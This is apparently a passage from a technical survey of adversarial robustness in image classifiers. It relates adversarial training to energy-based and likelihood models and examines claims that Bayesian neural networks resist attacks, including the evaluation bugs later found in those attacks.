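| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

As with the Gaussian, adversarial training raised the NLL on clean data and greatly reduced the damage from attacks. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images avoided most of the increase on clean data. The ordinary model's density evidently falls extremely steeply just outside the set of natural images, and adversarial training makes it much flatter there.

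In these experiments the adversary attacked the density of the inputs directly, but in ordinary adversarial training it attacks a classifier, which seems to have no such density.

### A classifier as a model of its inputs

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get a density from a classifier's logits. Write f_y(x) for the logit of label y. Softmax gives p(y | x, θ) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x)). The same logits also define a joint distribution over inputs and labels:

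p(x, y | θ) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σₖ ∫ exp(f_k(x)) dx

Summing the joint distribution over the labels gives the density of the input, p(x | θ) = Σₖ exp(f_k(x)) / Z(θ). Dividing the joint distribution by this density returns the softmax, so the classifier's predictions do not change. In an energy-based model, the energy is the negative log of the unnormalised density. Here the energy of an input with its label is E(x, y) = −f_y(x), and the energy of the input alone is E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k(x)).

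Cross-entropy training leaves part of this density undetermined. The logits (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give the first label a probability of 0.881, but an input with the second pair has a density 20 times higher. Fitting the density therefore requires the joint likelihood, whose logarithm is f_y(x) − log Z(θ). The gradient of log Z is

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z) Σₖ ∫ exp(f_k(x)) ∇f_k(x) dx = E[∇f_ŷ(x̂)]

where the pair (x̂, ŷ) is a random draw from the model. This gives

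∇ log p(x, y | θ) = ∇f_y(x) − E[∇f_ŷ(x̂)]

The first term, the positive phase, raises the logits for real images paired with their labels. The second, the negative phase, lowers the logits for image-label pairs drawn from the model. The two terms cancel on average when the model's samples match the data in every respect that the parameters can adjust.

The hardest step is drawing images from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient search that Abram applies to perturbations, but took steps towards higher density. They split the objective into log p(y | x) and log p(x), only the second of which requires sampling. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. They noted that JEM resembles adversarial training, since both use gradients to generate inputs and then train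 the network on them.

### The claim of biased maximum likelihood

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, of adversarial training, turned this resemblance into a derivation. They conclude that adversarial training is biased maximum likelihood for the joint model, with the attack in the role of negative sampling. Leaving out PGD's sign function and projection, they compare these two updates:

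PGD: x̂ ← x̂ + α ∇ log Σₖ exp(f_k(x̂)) − α ∇f_y(x̂)

Langevin: x̂ ← x̂ + α ∇ log Σₖ exp(f_k(x̂)) + √(2α) × noise

Both updates use gradients with respect to the input, and both contain a term that moves x̂ towards higher density under the model. PGD also has a term that pushes x̂ away from the true label. It starts at a real image and stays within ε of it.

The extra term can reverse the direction of the search. The three-weight logistic classifier can be written with logits ½w·x and −½w·x without changing its predictions. At the input (1, 0.5, 1), the shared term is then 0.38w and the extra term is −0.5w, so the attack moves along −w, while Langevin dynamics would drift along +w. The supposed sampler therefore moves toward lower density under the model. At the worst perturbed input, (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), the density is 25% lower than at the clean one.

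For the parameter update, Wang and colleagues add and subtract ∇f_y(x̂), the gradient for the sampled image with the real image's label. The average likelihood gradient then splits in two:

E[∇f_y(x) − ∇f_y(x̂)] + E[∇f_y(x̂) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂)]

They call the first part the consistency gradient and the second the contrastive gradient. Averaging over the model's label ŷ turns the contrastive gradient into E[∇ log p(y | x̂, θ)]. If x̂ is an attacked copy of x, a step along this gradient is a step of adversarial training.

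The bias comes partly from that condition. In the likelihood gradient, x̂ is drawn from the model independently of the training pair (x, y), so the contrastive gradient would pair each generated image with a random label from the data. On CIFAR-10, this would push the classifier to give each class a probability of 10% whatever the image shows. The gradient is useful for training the classifier only after the attack replaces the independent draw with a perturbed copy of x, for which y is still the right label.

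Adversarial training also drops the consistency gradient. With attacked copies in place of model samples, this gradient would raise the true label's logit on the clean image and lower it on the attacked one. In the logistic example the two parts are:

| Part of the update | Change in the weights (2, −1, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Contrastive (adversarial training) | (0.184, 0.184, 0.184) |
| Consistency (dropped) | (0.125, −0.125, 0.125) |

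The consistency gradient makes every weight larger in absolute value, which increases the harm an L∞ attack can do. So in this example adversarial training is robust partly because it leaves out this part of the likelihood gradient.

TRADES does not supply the missing part of the likelihood gradient. Wang and colleagues say that it restores consistency because its penalty is smallest when the clean and attacked predictions agree. But reducing the penalty brings those predictions closer together, whereas following the consistency gradient widens the gap between their logits.

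JEM's gradient is also biased, because its sampler runs for only a limited number of steps. Running a suitable sampler for longer would in principle reduce that bias, but running PGD for longer finds a more harmful perturbation, which is no closer to a random draw from the model.

The algebra also applies to inputs other than adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues note that using the real image as x̂ gives ordinary cross-entropy training. The consistency gradient is then zero, and the contrastive gradient is ∇ log p(y | x, θ). By the same argument, using an image with random noise added would give noise augmentation. All these methods are biased maximum likelihood in the same sense, so describing adversarial training this way is not enough to explain why it behaves differently from the others.

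### Flattening the energy around the data

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, used the same energies but emphasised how adversarial training differs from energy-based training. The NLL of a label is E(x, y) − E(x), so an attack can succeed by raising E(x, y), the energy of the image with its true label. Adversarial training then lowers the energy of the attacked image, whereas energy-based training searches for low-energy images and raises their energy. Both can leave a region of low, fairly flat energy around real images.

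Zhu and colleagues tracked these changes over 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks consistently raised E(x, y), and the parameter updates consistently lowered it. The effect of the updates on E(x) fluctuated around zero, so training did little to fit the density of the images themselves.

A two-class calculation suggests why. If the model gives the true label probability p on the attacked image, and a gradient step moves the two logits freely, the step changes E(x) in proportion to −(1 − p)(2p − 1). It lowers E(x) if the attack failed to change the predicted label and raises it if the attack succeeded. Both outcomes are common during adversarial training, so the changes partly cancel.

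Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured the difference in energy between CIFAR-10 images before and after an attack. The average difference was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for a network trained with PGD. Accuracy under PGD was 0.1%, 7% and 55% respectively. The flattening account fits these figures better than the idea that PGD is a substitute for Langevin sampling, because JEM uses Langevin sampling but was much closer in robustness to the ordinary network than to the PGD-trained one.

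### Images from robust classifiers

Both accounts try to explain a 2019 finding by Santurkar and colleagues. Starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to make a robust classifier more confident in a chosen class produces a recognisable picture of that class. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure tends to produce images far from real data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary classifier's energy, which is steep around real images and has its low-energy region elsewhere, so following it downhill leads away from natural images.

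The joint model also predicts how best to generate images. Increasing log p(y | x) raises the logit of the chosen class but lowers the density p(x). Increasing only the logit, with Langevin noise, corresponds to sampling from p(x | y). Wang and colleagues tested this on the robust network that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They scored the images with two standard measures. The Inception score (IS) is high if an image-recognition network confidently assigns the images to a variety of classes. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.

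| Source of CIFAR-10 images | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier, raising log p(y given x) | 9.26 | 56.7 |
| Robust classifier, raising the logit | 9.77 | 56.3 |
| Robust classifier, raising the logit and p(x) | 9.80 | 55.9 |
| JEM | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020 | 9.46 | 3.2 |

The change the theory recommends raised the Inception score by about half a point and barely affected FID. Wang and colleagues also compare their Inception score of 9.80 with the 7.5 that Santurkar and colleagues reported, but most of that gain was already there when Wang and colleagues reran the older method, which scored 9.26. The high FID means the generated images are still far from the real distribution. Wang and colleagues found that the images had realistic overall shapes but often had flaws in local detail.

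The procedure also relies on more than the classifier. It starts from Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real images, and it limits how far each image can move from there. Jiang and colleagues show that WEAT, an energy-based form of adversarial training from 2024, had an FID of 30.7 with one kind of starting point and 177.9 with another. Such scores are therefore weak evidence about the density that a robust classifier has learned.

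Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by training classifiers on images with random noise. Classifiers trained with strong noise could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships, while those trained with weak noise could not, though both had almost the same accuracy on clean images. Random noise is a poor way to find high-energy inputs, which would explain why it has to be strong. The result suggests that generation depends only on lowering the energy in a wide enough region around the data, and not on an adversary.

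Wang and colleagues extended their method to networks trained without labels, which use a second view of the same image in place of the label. Images from a small robust network of this kind had an FID of 36.4, better than the 55.9 from the larger, supervised network.

### Training for accuracy, robustness and generation

If adversarial training neglects E(x), one can add the missing likelihood term. Zhu and colleagues' method, Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), attacks E(x, y) directly and then maximises the joint likelihood of the attacked image and its label, using Langevin samples for the negative phase. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255, except for the missing robustness figures:

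| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | – | 7.50 | 60.9 |
| JEM | 92.9% | 6.1% | 8.66 | 38.4 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 30.6% | 8.80 | 38.2 |

JEAT generated slightly better images than JEM and was much more robust, but its robust accuracy was well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) combined the methods at the sampling stage instead. It used an attack to move noise towards a class, then Langevin steps to lower the energy, and scored better than either a robust classifier or JEM alone.

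Jiang and colleagues aimed for all three abilities at once with a method they call EB-JDAT. They model the clean image x, the attacked image x̃ and the label together:

p(x, x̃, y | θ) = p(x | θ) p(x̃ | x, θ) p(y | x, x̃, θ)

The method trains the first factor with JEM-style sampling and the last with cross-entropy on attacked images. For the middle factor, an attacker looks for the nearby image with the highest energy, and training narrows the energy gap between it and the clean image. This is not quite a likelihood either, because the gradient of log p(x̃ | x, θ) would need a negative phase with attacked images drawn from the model, and the method uses the clean image instead. The resulting term lowers the energy of attacked images relative to clean ones, whereas Wang and colleagues' consistency gradient would raise it.

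An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows what each factor contributes:

| Training terms | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 |
| The same plus the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 |
| The same plus the density of clean images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 |

The energy gap accounts for nearly all the improvement in generation. It also stabilised training, which collapsed at epoch 41 without it. Adding the likelihood term for clean images improved FID by only three points.

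Most of the robustness did not depend on either term. Training on attacked images with cross-entropy alone reached 63%, while the other adversarial training methods in the paper's main comparison reached between 50% and 56%. Something else in the training set-up must explain that difference, so the final result is only partly evidence that modelling the joint distribution helps.

EB-JDAT, built on a stronger version of JEM, reached 90.4% clean accuracy, 66.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.4. The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but its results list that number under PGD. Training took about 67 hours on one graphics card. Jiang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a million extra images from a diffusion model would take about 1,438 hours on the same card. That method reached 91.1% clean accuracy and 63.4% under AutoAttack.

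Researchers working on joint models in 2026 still have to deal with the sampling step. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) reports that JEM generates worse images than dedicated generative models and describes its sampling as a bottleneck that later work addressed. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), improved versions of JEM either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separate generator network, and researchers have tested these models almost only on images. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) compares two ways of running the loop, also on images (CIFAR-10).

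## What the probabilistic readings imply about robustness

The evidence that the joint models are robust, like the evidence for most of the earlier methods, comes from testing them against attacks. A low value of a training objective at an input also gives a guarantee about the perturbations around that input, and the strength of this guarantee depends on whether the objective takes the worst perturbation or an average.

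### What a low loss guarantees

If the exact worst-case loss at an input is below log 2 (about 0.693), the true label has a probability above ½ under every perturbation in the set. No other label can be as probable, so the classifier is right throughout the set. This follows from the definition of a maximum alone, whether or not the loss is a likelihood.

With more than two classes, a higher loss does not imply a mistake. Among ten classes, the most probable label can have a probability just above 0.1, so a correct prediction can have an NLL of almost 2.30.

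The marginalised likelihood gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the true label's probability p averages 0.99 over the noise, so 1 − p averages 0.01. For any misclassified perturbation, 1 − p is at least ½. By Markov's inequality, which also gave the bound for Probabilistic Adversarial Training, at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of perturbations drawn from the noise are misclassified.

The same argument works for the whole family of tilted losses. If the tilted loss at an input is L, the misclassified share of the noise is at most

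(exp(γL) − 1) / (2^γ − 1)

For positive γ, exp(γℓ) − 1 is never negative and is at least 2^γ − 1 on every misclassified perturbation, so Markov's inequality applies. For negative γ, both signs flip. The table gives the bound for a loss of 0.05:

| γ | Objective | Largest possible misclassified share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Exact likelihood | 9.8% |
| 0 | Noise augmentation | 7.2% |
| 1 | Tilted loss | 5.1% |
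| 10 | Tilted loss | 0.06% |
| 100 | Tilted loss | about 1 in 10²⁸ |
| +∞ | Adversarial training | none |

A loss of 0.05 is harder to reach at a larger γ, because the tilted loss rises with γ. In high dimensions, an attack can succeed even if only a tiny share of the allowed perturbations cause misclassification. For example, with a margin of 3.5 and noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.25, the linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.02 gives the true label an average probability of 97%. Markov's inequality then bounds the misclassified share at 6%. The actual share is below 1 in 10¹⁶⁰, but the worst perturbation still lowers the margin to −0.42 and changes the label.

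### Where the guarantees stop

These bounds apply to one input with a known label. At deployment the label is unknown, so its NLL cannot be computed. One can check that the predicted label keeps a probability above ½ throughout the set, but a prediction that passes this check can still be wrong. Low worst-case loss on the training images also doesn't guarantee low worst-case loss on new ones. If future images come from the same source as the test images, one can estimate the share that would pass certification by certifying a random sample of test images. With 10,000 images and a pass rate of 75%, the standard error of this estimate is 0.4 percentage points.

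The guarantee also assumes that the true label stays the same across the perturbation set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study in which people looked at CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the paper's best network. It estimates that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. On such an image, a worst-case loss below log 2 would mean that the classifier predicts a label that people reject.

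A model that is robust to one perturbation set may not be robust to another. For example, if a linear classifier's only nonzero weight is 8, on one pixel, an L∞ attack of radius 8/255 can lower its margin by only about 0.25. An L2 attack of radius 0.5 can change that pixel by 0.5 and lower the margin by 4. *Auto-ART* therefore attacks each model in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms.

A further gap opens when the search misses the maximum. PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a PGD loss below log 2 certifies nothing. Cheaper searches can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with several one-step attacks:

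| Radius | Fast gradient sign | With random start | With added noise | The paper's l^p variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

At 8/255, the network trained with the plain fast gradient sign method still classified 84.9% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy did not reveal its lack of robustness. Each training step was a valid maximum likelihood step on the perturbed images, but those images were not the worst-case ones.

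Accuracy under even a 50-step PGD attack can overstate a network's robustness. The l^p variant scored 51.3% against this attack at 8/255, nine points more than against AutoAttack. Part of that gap may come from the loss PGD uses rather than from its search, since the perturbation with the highest NLL does not always change the predicted label. The gap is often smaller. For networks trained with ten-step PGD, Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one point when the attack takes 40 steps and targets the difference between scores instead of the NLL.

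### Consistency, calibration and coverage

Unlike maximum likelihood, adversarial training is not consistent. In the earlier one-weight and Gaussian examples, it converged to the wrong value even with unlimited data. Coverage also fails, since the Gibbs posterior for linear regression settled many standard deviations from the true weight.

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the labels to which it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. A miscalibrated classifier's probabilities can be too high or too low. A flexible model fitted by maximum likelihood becomes calibrated with enough data, because the average NLL is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies. In the one-weight example, adversarial training made the classifier underconfident, giving a probability of 77% to a label that occurs 88% of the time.

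The opposite error appears if training can change the score at an input but not how far the adversary can move it. Suppose that the label is +1 in 90% of cases and the adversary can move the score by 1. The score s that minimises the average worst-case loss satisfies

0.9 / (1 + exp(s − 1)) = 0.1 / (1 + exp(−s − 1))

The solution is s = 3.10, which gives +1 a clean probability of 96%. Without the adversary, s would be 2.20 and the probability 90%. Adversarial training raises the score to allow for the attack, which helps the common label more than it hurts the rare one.

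The marginalised likelihood can keep consistency and calibration, but only if labels actually depend on the noisy input as specified in the model. Even then, calibration applies to the noise-averaged prediction r, not to the classifier's output p at a particular image.

Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* compares them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and finds an average deficit of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 for L∞ attacks of radius 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for radius 4/255. These are rough estimates, because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from published results with different training recipes. One would expect some loss when the training objective does not target the distribution of labels for clean images.

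### Can averaging over a posterior be enough?

Another line of work leaves the adversary out of training. It uses an ordinary likelihood, in the hope that averaging predictions over the posterior will make a network robust. The best-known theoretical support comes from Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over the posterior, is zero at almost every natural input. An attack that follows this averaged gradient therefore has no direction in which to change the input.

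The assumptions are strong. The network is wide enough to represent any function it needs, the data are unlimited, training has fully converged, the prior is flat and the posterior is exact. The natural inputs also lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.

In this argument, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so its loss is zero everywhere on the manifold. Because the loss does not change along the manifold, any remaining gradient must be at right angles to it. The data do not constrain the network in those directions, so for each network with such a gradient v, there is another that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has the gradient −v. With a flat prior, the two should be equally probable, so their gradients cancel.

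For example, suppose the second coordinate x₂ is zero in all the data, and the posterior contains two equally likely classifiers, with scores 5x₁ + 3x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂. At the input (1, 0), both give the label +1 a probability of 99.3%, and their gradients in the x₂ direction cancel. If an attacker raises x₂ to 2, the scores become 11 and −1. The second classifier is now wrong, but the average probability of +1 is still 63%. At x₂ = 4 the average is just over 50%, and it never falls below 50%, so averaging preserves the predicted label in this symmetrical case but not the confidence.

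The cancellation requires every network to have a partner, and the two must also have equal posterior probability. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) say that the earlier paper had only conjectured the cancellation, and they prove it for a narrower case. Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The Gaussian process's posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of terms K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input.

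If K depends on the dot product x·xᵢ and all the data lie in a flat subspace, moving x by a small step v at right angles to the subspace does not change the posterior mean, because each dot product changes by v·xᵢ, which is zero. The proof holds for a data set of any size. It still requires infinite width and exact inference, and the flat subspace is a stronger assumption than the smooth manifold assumed in 2020. Pixels that are black in every training image satisfy this assumption, but natural images as a whole do not lie in a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately on curved manifolds too.

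Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the average gradient vanishes at natural inputs, while the worst-case loss depends on the whole ball around each input. PGD usually starts from a random point in that ball, which will tend to lie off the manifold, where the average gradient need not be zero. The gradients of individual networks do not vanish either.

### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with attacks limited to an L∞ radius of 0.1. They approximated the posterior by variational inference and by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. For each of 500 test images, they averaged the gradient over 250 networks sampled from the posterior. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

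| Data and method | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, fast gradient sign | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, perturbations with random signs did more harm than either gradient-based attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients make such attacks ineffective. But it also means that PGD missed harmful perturbations. For the HMC network on MNIST, accuracy against the worst perturbation is at most 85%, even if accuracy under PGD is higher.

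The 2022 paper reports less extreme figures. It tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST, again with a radius of 0.1. PGD failed on 86% of images when the posterior came from HMC, on 51% when it came from variational inference, and on 33% for an ordinary network. The HMC network was the least accurate on clean images, at 91% against 98% for the ordinary one. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs gave the same ranking. Across more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate networks were also more robust when trained with HMC, while variational inference showed the usual trade-off between the two.

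### Re-running the attacks

Feng et al. examined the public code behind these results and found three faults in the attacks.

The code applied softmax twice. A BNN's averaged output is already a set of probabilities, but the code passed it to a standard loss function that expects raw scores and applies softmax itself. With ten classes, this limits the loss to between 1.46, for a prediction that is certain and right, and 2.46, for one that is certain and wrong. The attack therefore has much less room to increase the loss.

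The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although the attacker's target is the loss of the averaged prediction. The two gradients agree if every network gives the true label the same probability, as in the limit of the theorem. Otherwise, averaging the gradients can make the attack weaker. Salman and colleagues had encountered the same problem when attacking smoothed classifiers.

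Finally, the networks' raw scores were so large that the computation overflowed and returned a gradient of exactly zero for many images. PGD cannot move an image whose gradient is zero, so the code counted these images as robust.

With these faults corrected, the robustness disappeared:

| MNIST network | PGD accuracy, as reported | PGD accuracy, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 97.0% | 2.2% |
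| Variational | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng et al. then trained their own BNNs with HMC and three approximate methods. Their attack took 40 PGD steps against the loss of the averaged prediction, with ten networks sampled from the posterior at each step. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, a convolutional BNN sampled by HMC was 99.3% accurate on clean images and 0.6% accurate under attack. An ordinary network of the same design was 1.1% accurate under attack. On FashionMNIST, with a radius of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 6.7% for the BNN and 8.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, with the usual radius of 8/255, it was between 4.2% and 5.3% for BNNs trained with the three approximate methods and 4.7% for an ordinary network.

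The MNIST radius of 0.3 is three times the one that Carbone and colleagues used, which makes the attack much stronger. But Feng et al. found no significant advantage for BNNs at smaller radii either. They do not dispute the theorem. Their HMC networks have finite width and were trained on finite data, and HMC is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Carbone and colleagues had acknowledged that there is no rigorous test of how close a given network is to the limit. The theorem may therefore be correct but not apply to any network that someone can train today.

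### Attacking the uncertainty

A BNN that misclassifies an attacked image might still be useful if its prediction had high uncertainty. Feng et al. tested this by taking equal numbers of clean and attacked images and discarding those with the most uncertain predictions. They averaged accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector of attacks would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that discards all the clean images first 12.5%.

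The attack used 40 steps to change the predicted label and another 40 to make the network more confident. On CIFAR-10 the BNNs scored about 20%, so they mostly rejected the clean images and kept the attacked ones. On MNIST the approximate methods scored between 18% and 27%. HMC scored 60%, slightly better than chance, so a more exact posterior may retain some useful uncertainty. But on FashionMNIST HMC also scored below chance, at 41%.

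*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks that need only samples from the posterior. One version moves an average under the predictive distribution, such as the expected label, towards a value the attacker chooses. Another moves the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution by reducing the KL divergence between them.

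Sampling makes the gradients hard to estimate without bias. The gradient for an expected label contains the product of two averages, so the attack draws a separate sample for each. The gradient for a whole distribution contains a ratio of averages, and estimates of that ratio are biased at any fixed sample size. The attack therefore combines estimates from samples of random sizes so that the biases cancel on average.

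Arce and colleagues first attacked Bayesian linear regressions, for which the posterior has an exact formula. They tried to move each prediction to twice the average label. On the California Housing data, the typical distance between prediction and target fell from 2.27 to 0.36 with an L2 radius of 0.2, and to 0.025 with a radius of 0.5. On wine quality data, it fell from 5.94 to 1.39 with a radius of 0.5. Approximate inference can't explain these results, because the posterior is exact. The predictions are meant to change with the inputs, and an exact posterior doesn't prevent an attacker from exploiting that.

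Uncertainty was harder to manipulate in a linear model with plenty of data, because most of the predictive variance is then label noise, which does not depend on the input. With only ten training examples, uncertainty about the weights matters more, and the attack could raise the variance by moving inputs away from the training data. It still could not quadruple the variance for a point in the middle of the data.

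A small BNN for wine quality was easier to attack. In this scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 90%. The attacker does not need the agency's exact model. In a related test, which aimed to raise the wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3, an attack computed on a BNN with a different architecture did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the model. With a third of the training data, the attack missed the target by 0.73.

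Arce and colleagues trained a BNN on MNIST by variational inference and examined the entropy of its predictions. On clean data, entropy separated digits from pictures of letters, which the network had never seen. An attack with an L2 radius of 0.5 could raise the entropy for digits or lower it for letters, and either change almost removed the separation. Lowering entropy was harder than raising it. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units, so the result is weaker evidence about large BNNs than the CIFAR-10 tests of Feng et al.

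### What leads the benchmarks

If robustness depended on a likelihood or a posterior, one would expect the strongest models to use one. *VanillaBench* reviewed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) led all four rankings, which cover three data sets and two norms. The newest model on the leaderboard also dated from 2024.

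| Benchmark and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best before MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network without changing its weights. It records the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training set, and the network then replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit but carry little information about the label. Amini and colleagues derive the method from a penalty on the number of values that differ from their channel's mean, without using a likelihood or a posterior. The method adds 1.6 to 2.6 points, so nearly all the robustness comes from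 the earlier adversarial training.

The previous CIFAR-10 record, of about 74%, belonged to Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained with the TRADES loss, which can be read as a MAP estimate if one accepts a prior that depends on the inputs. Their version fits that reading less neatly because it also softens the training labels. They gained about three points over the earlier record of 70.7% by using more computation and 300 million synthetic images. The loss does not explain the gain, because the earlier record holder used it too. Their scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with further increases in computation and synthetic data. They estimate that human performance is also roughly 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

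Methods with an explicit probabilistic objective score lower, though they often use far less computation. For example, Jiang and colleagues' joint model reached 66.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but most of that robustness did not come from its likelihood terms.

One possible exception, outside RobustBench, is Stochastic-LWTA, a network whose units compete at random to pass on their signals. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists its AutoAttack accuracy as 82.6%. It is also trained with PGD, so randomness would explain at most part of the result. The figure also depends on how the attack handled that randomness. Early tests of BNNs handled it incorrectly, and the listing gives no details about how it was handled here.
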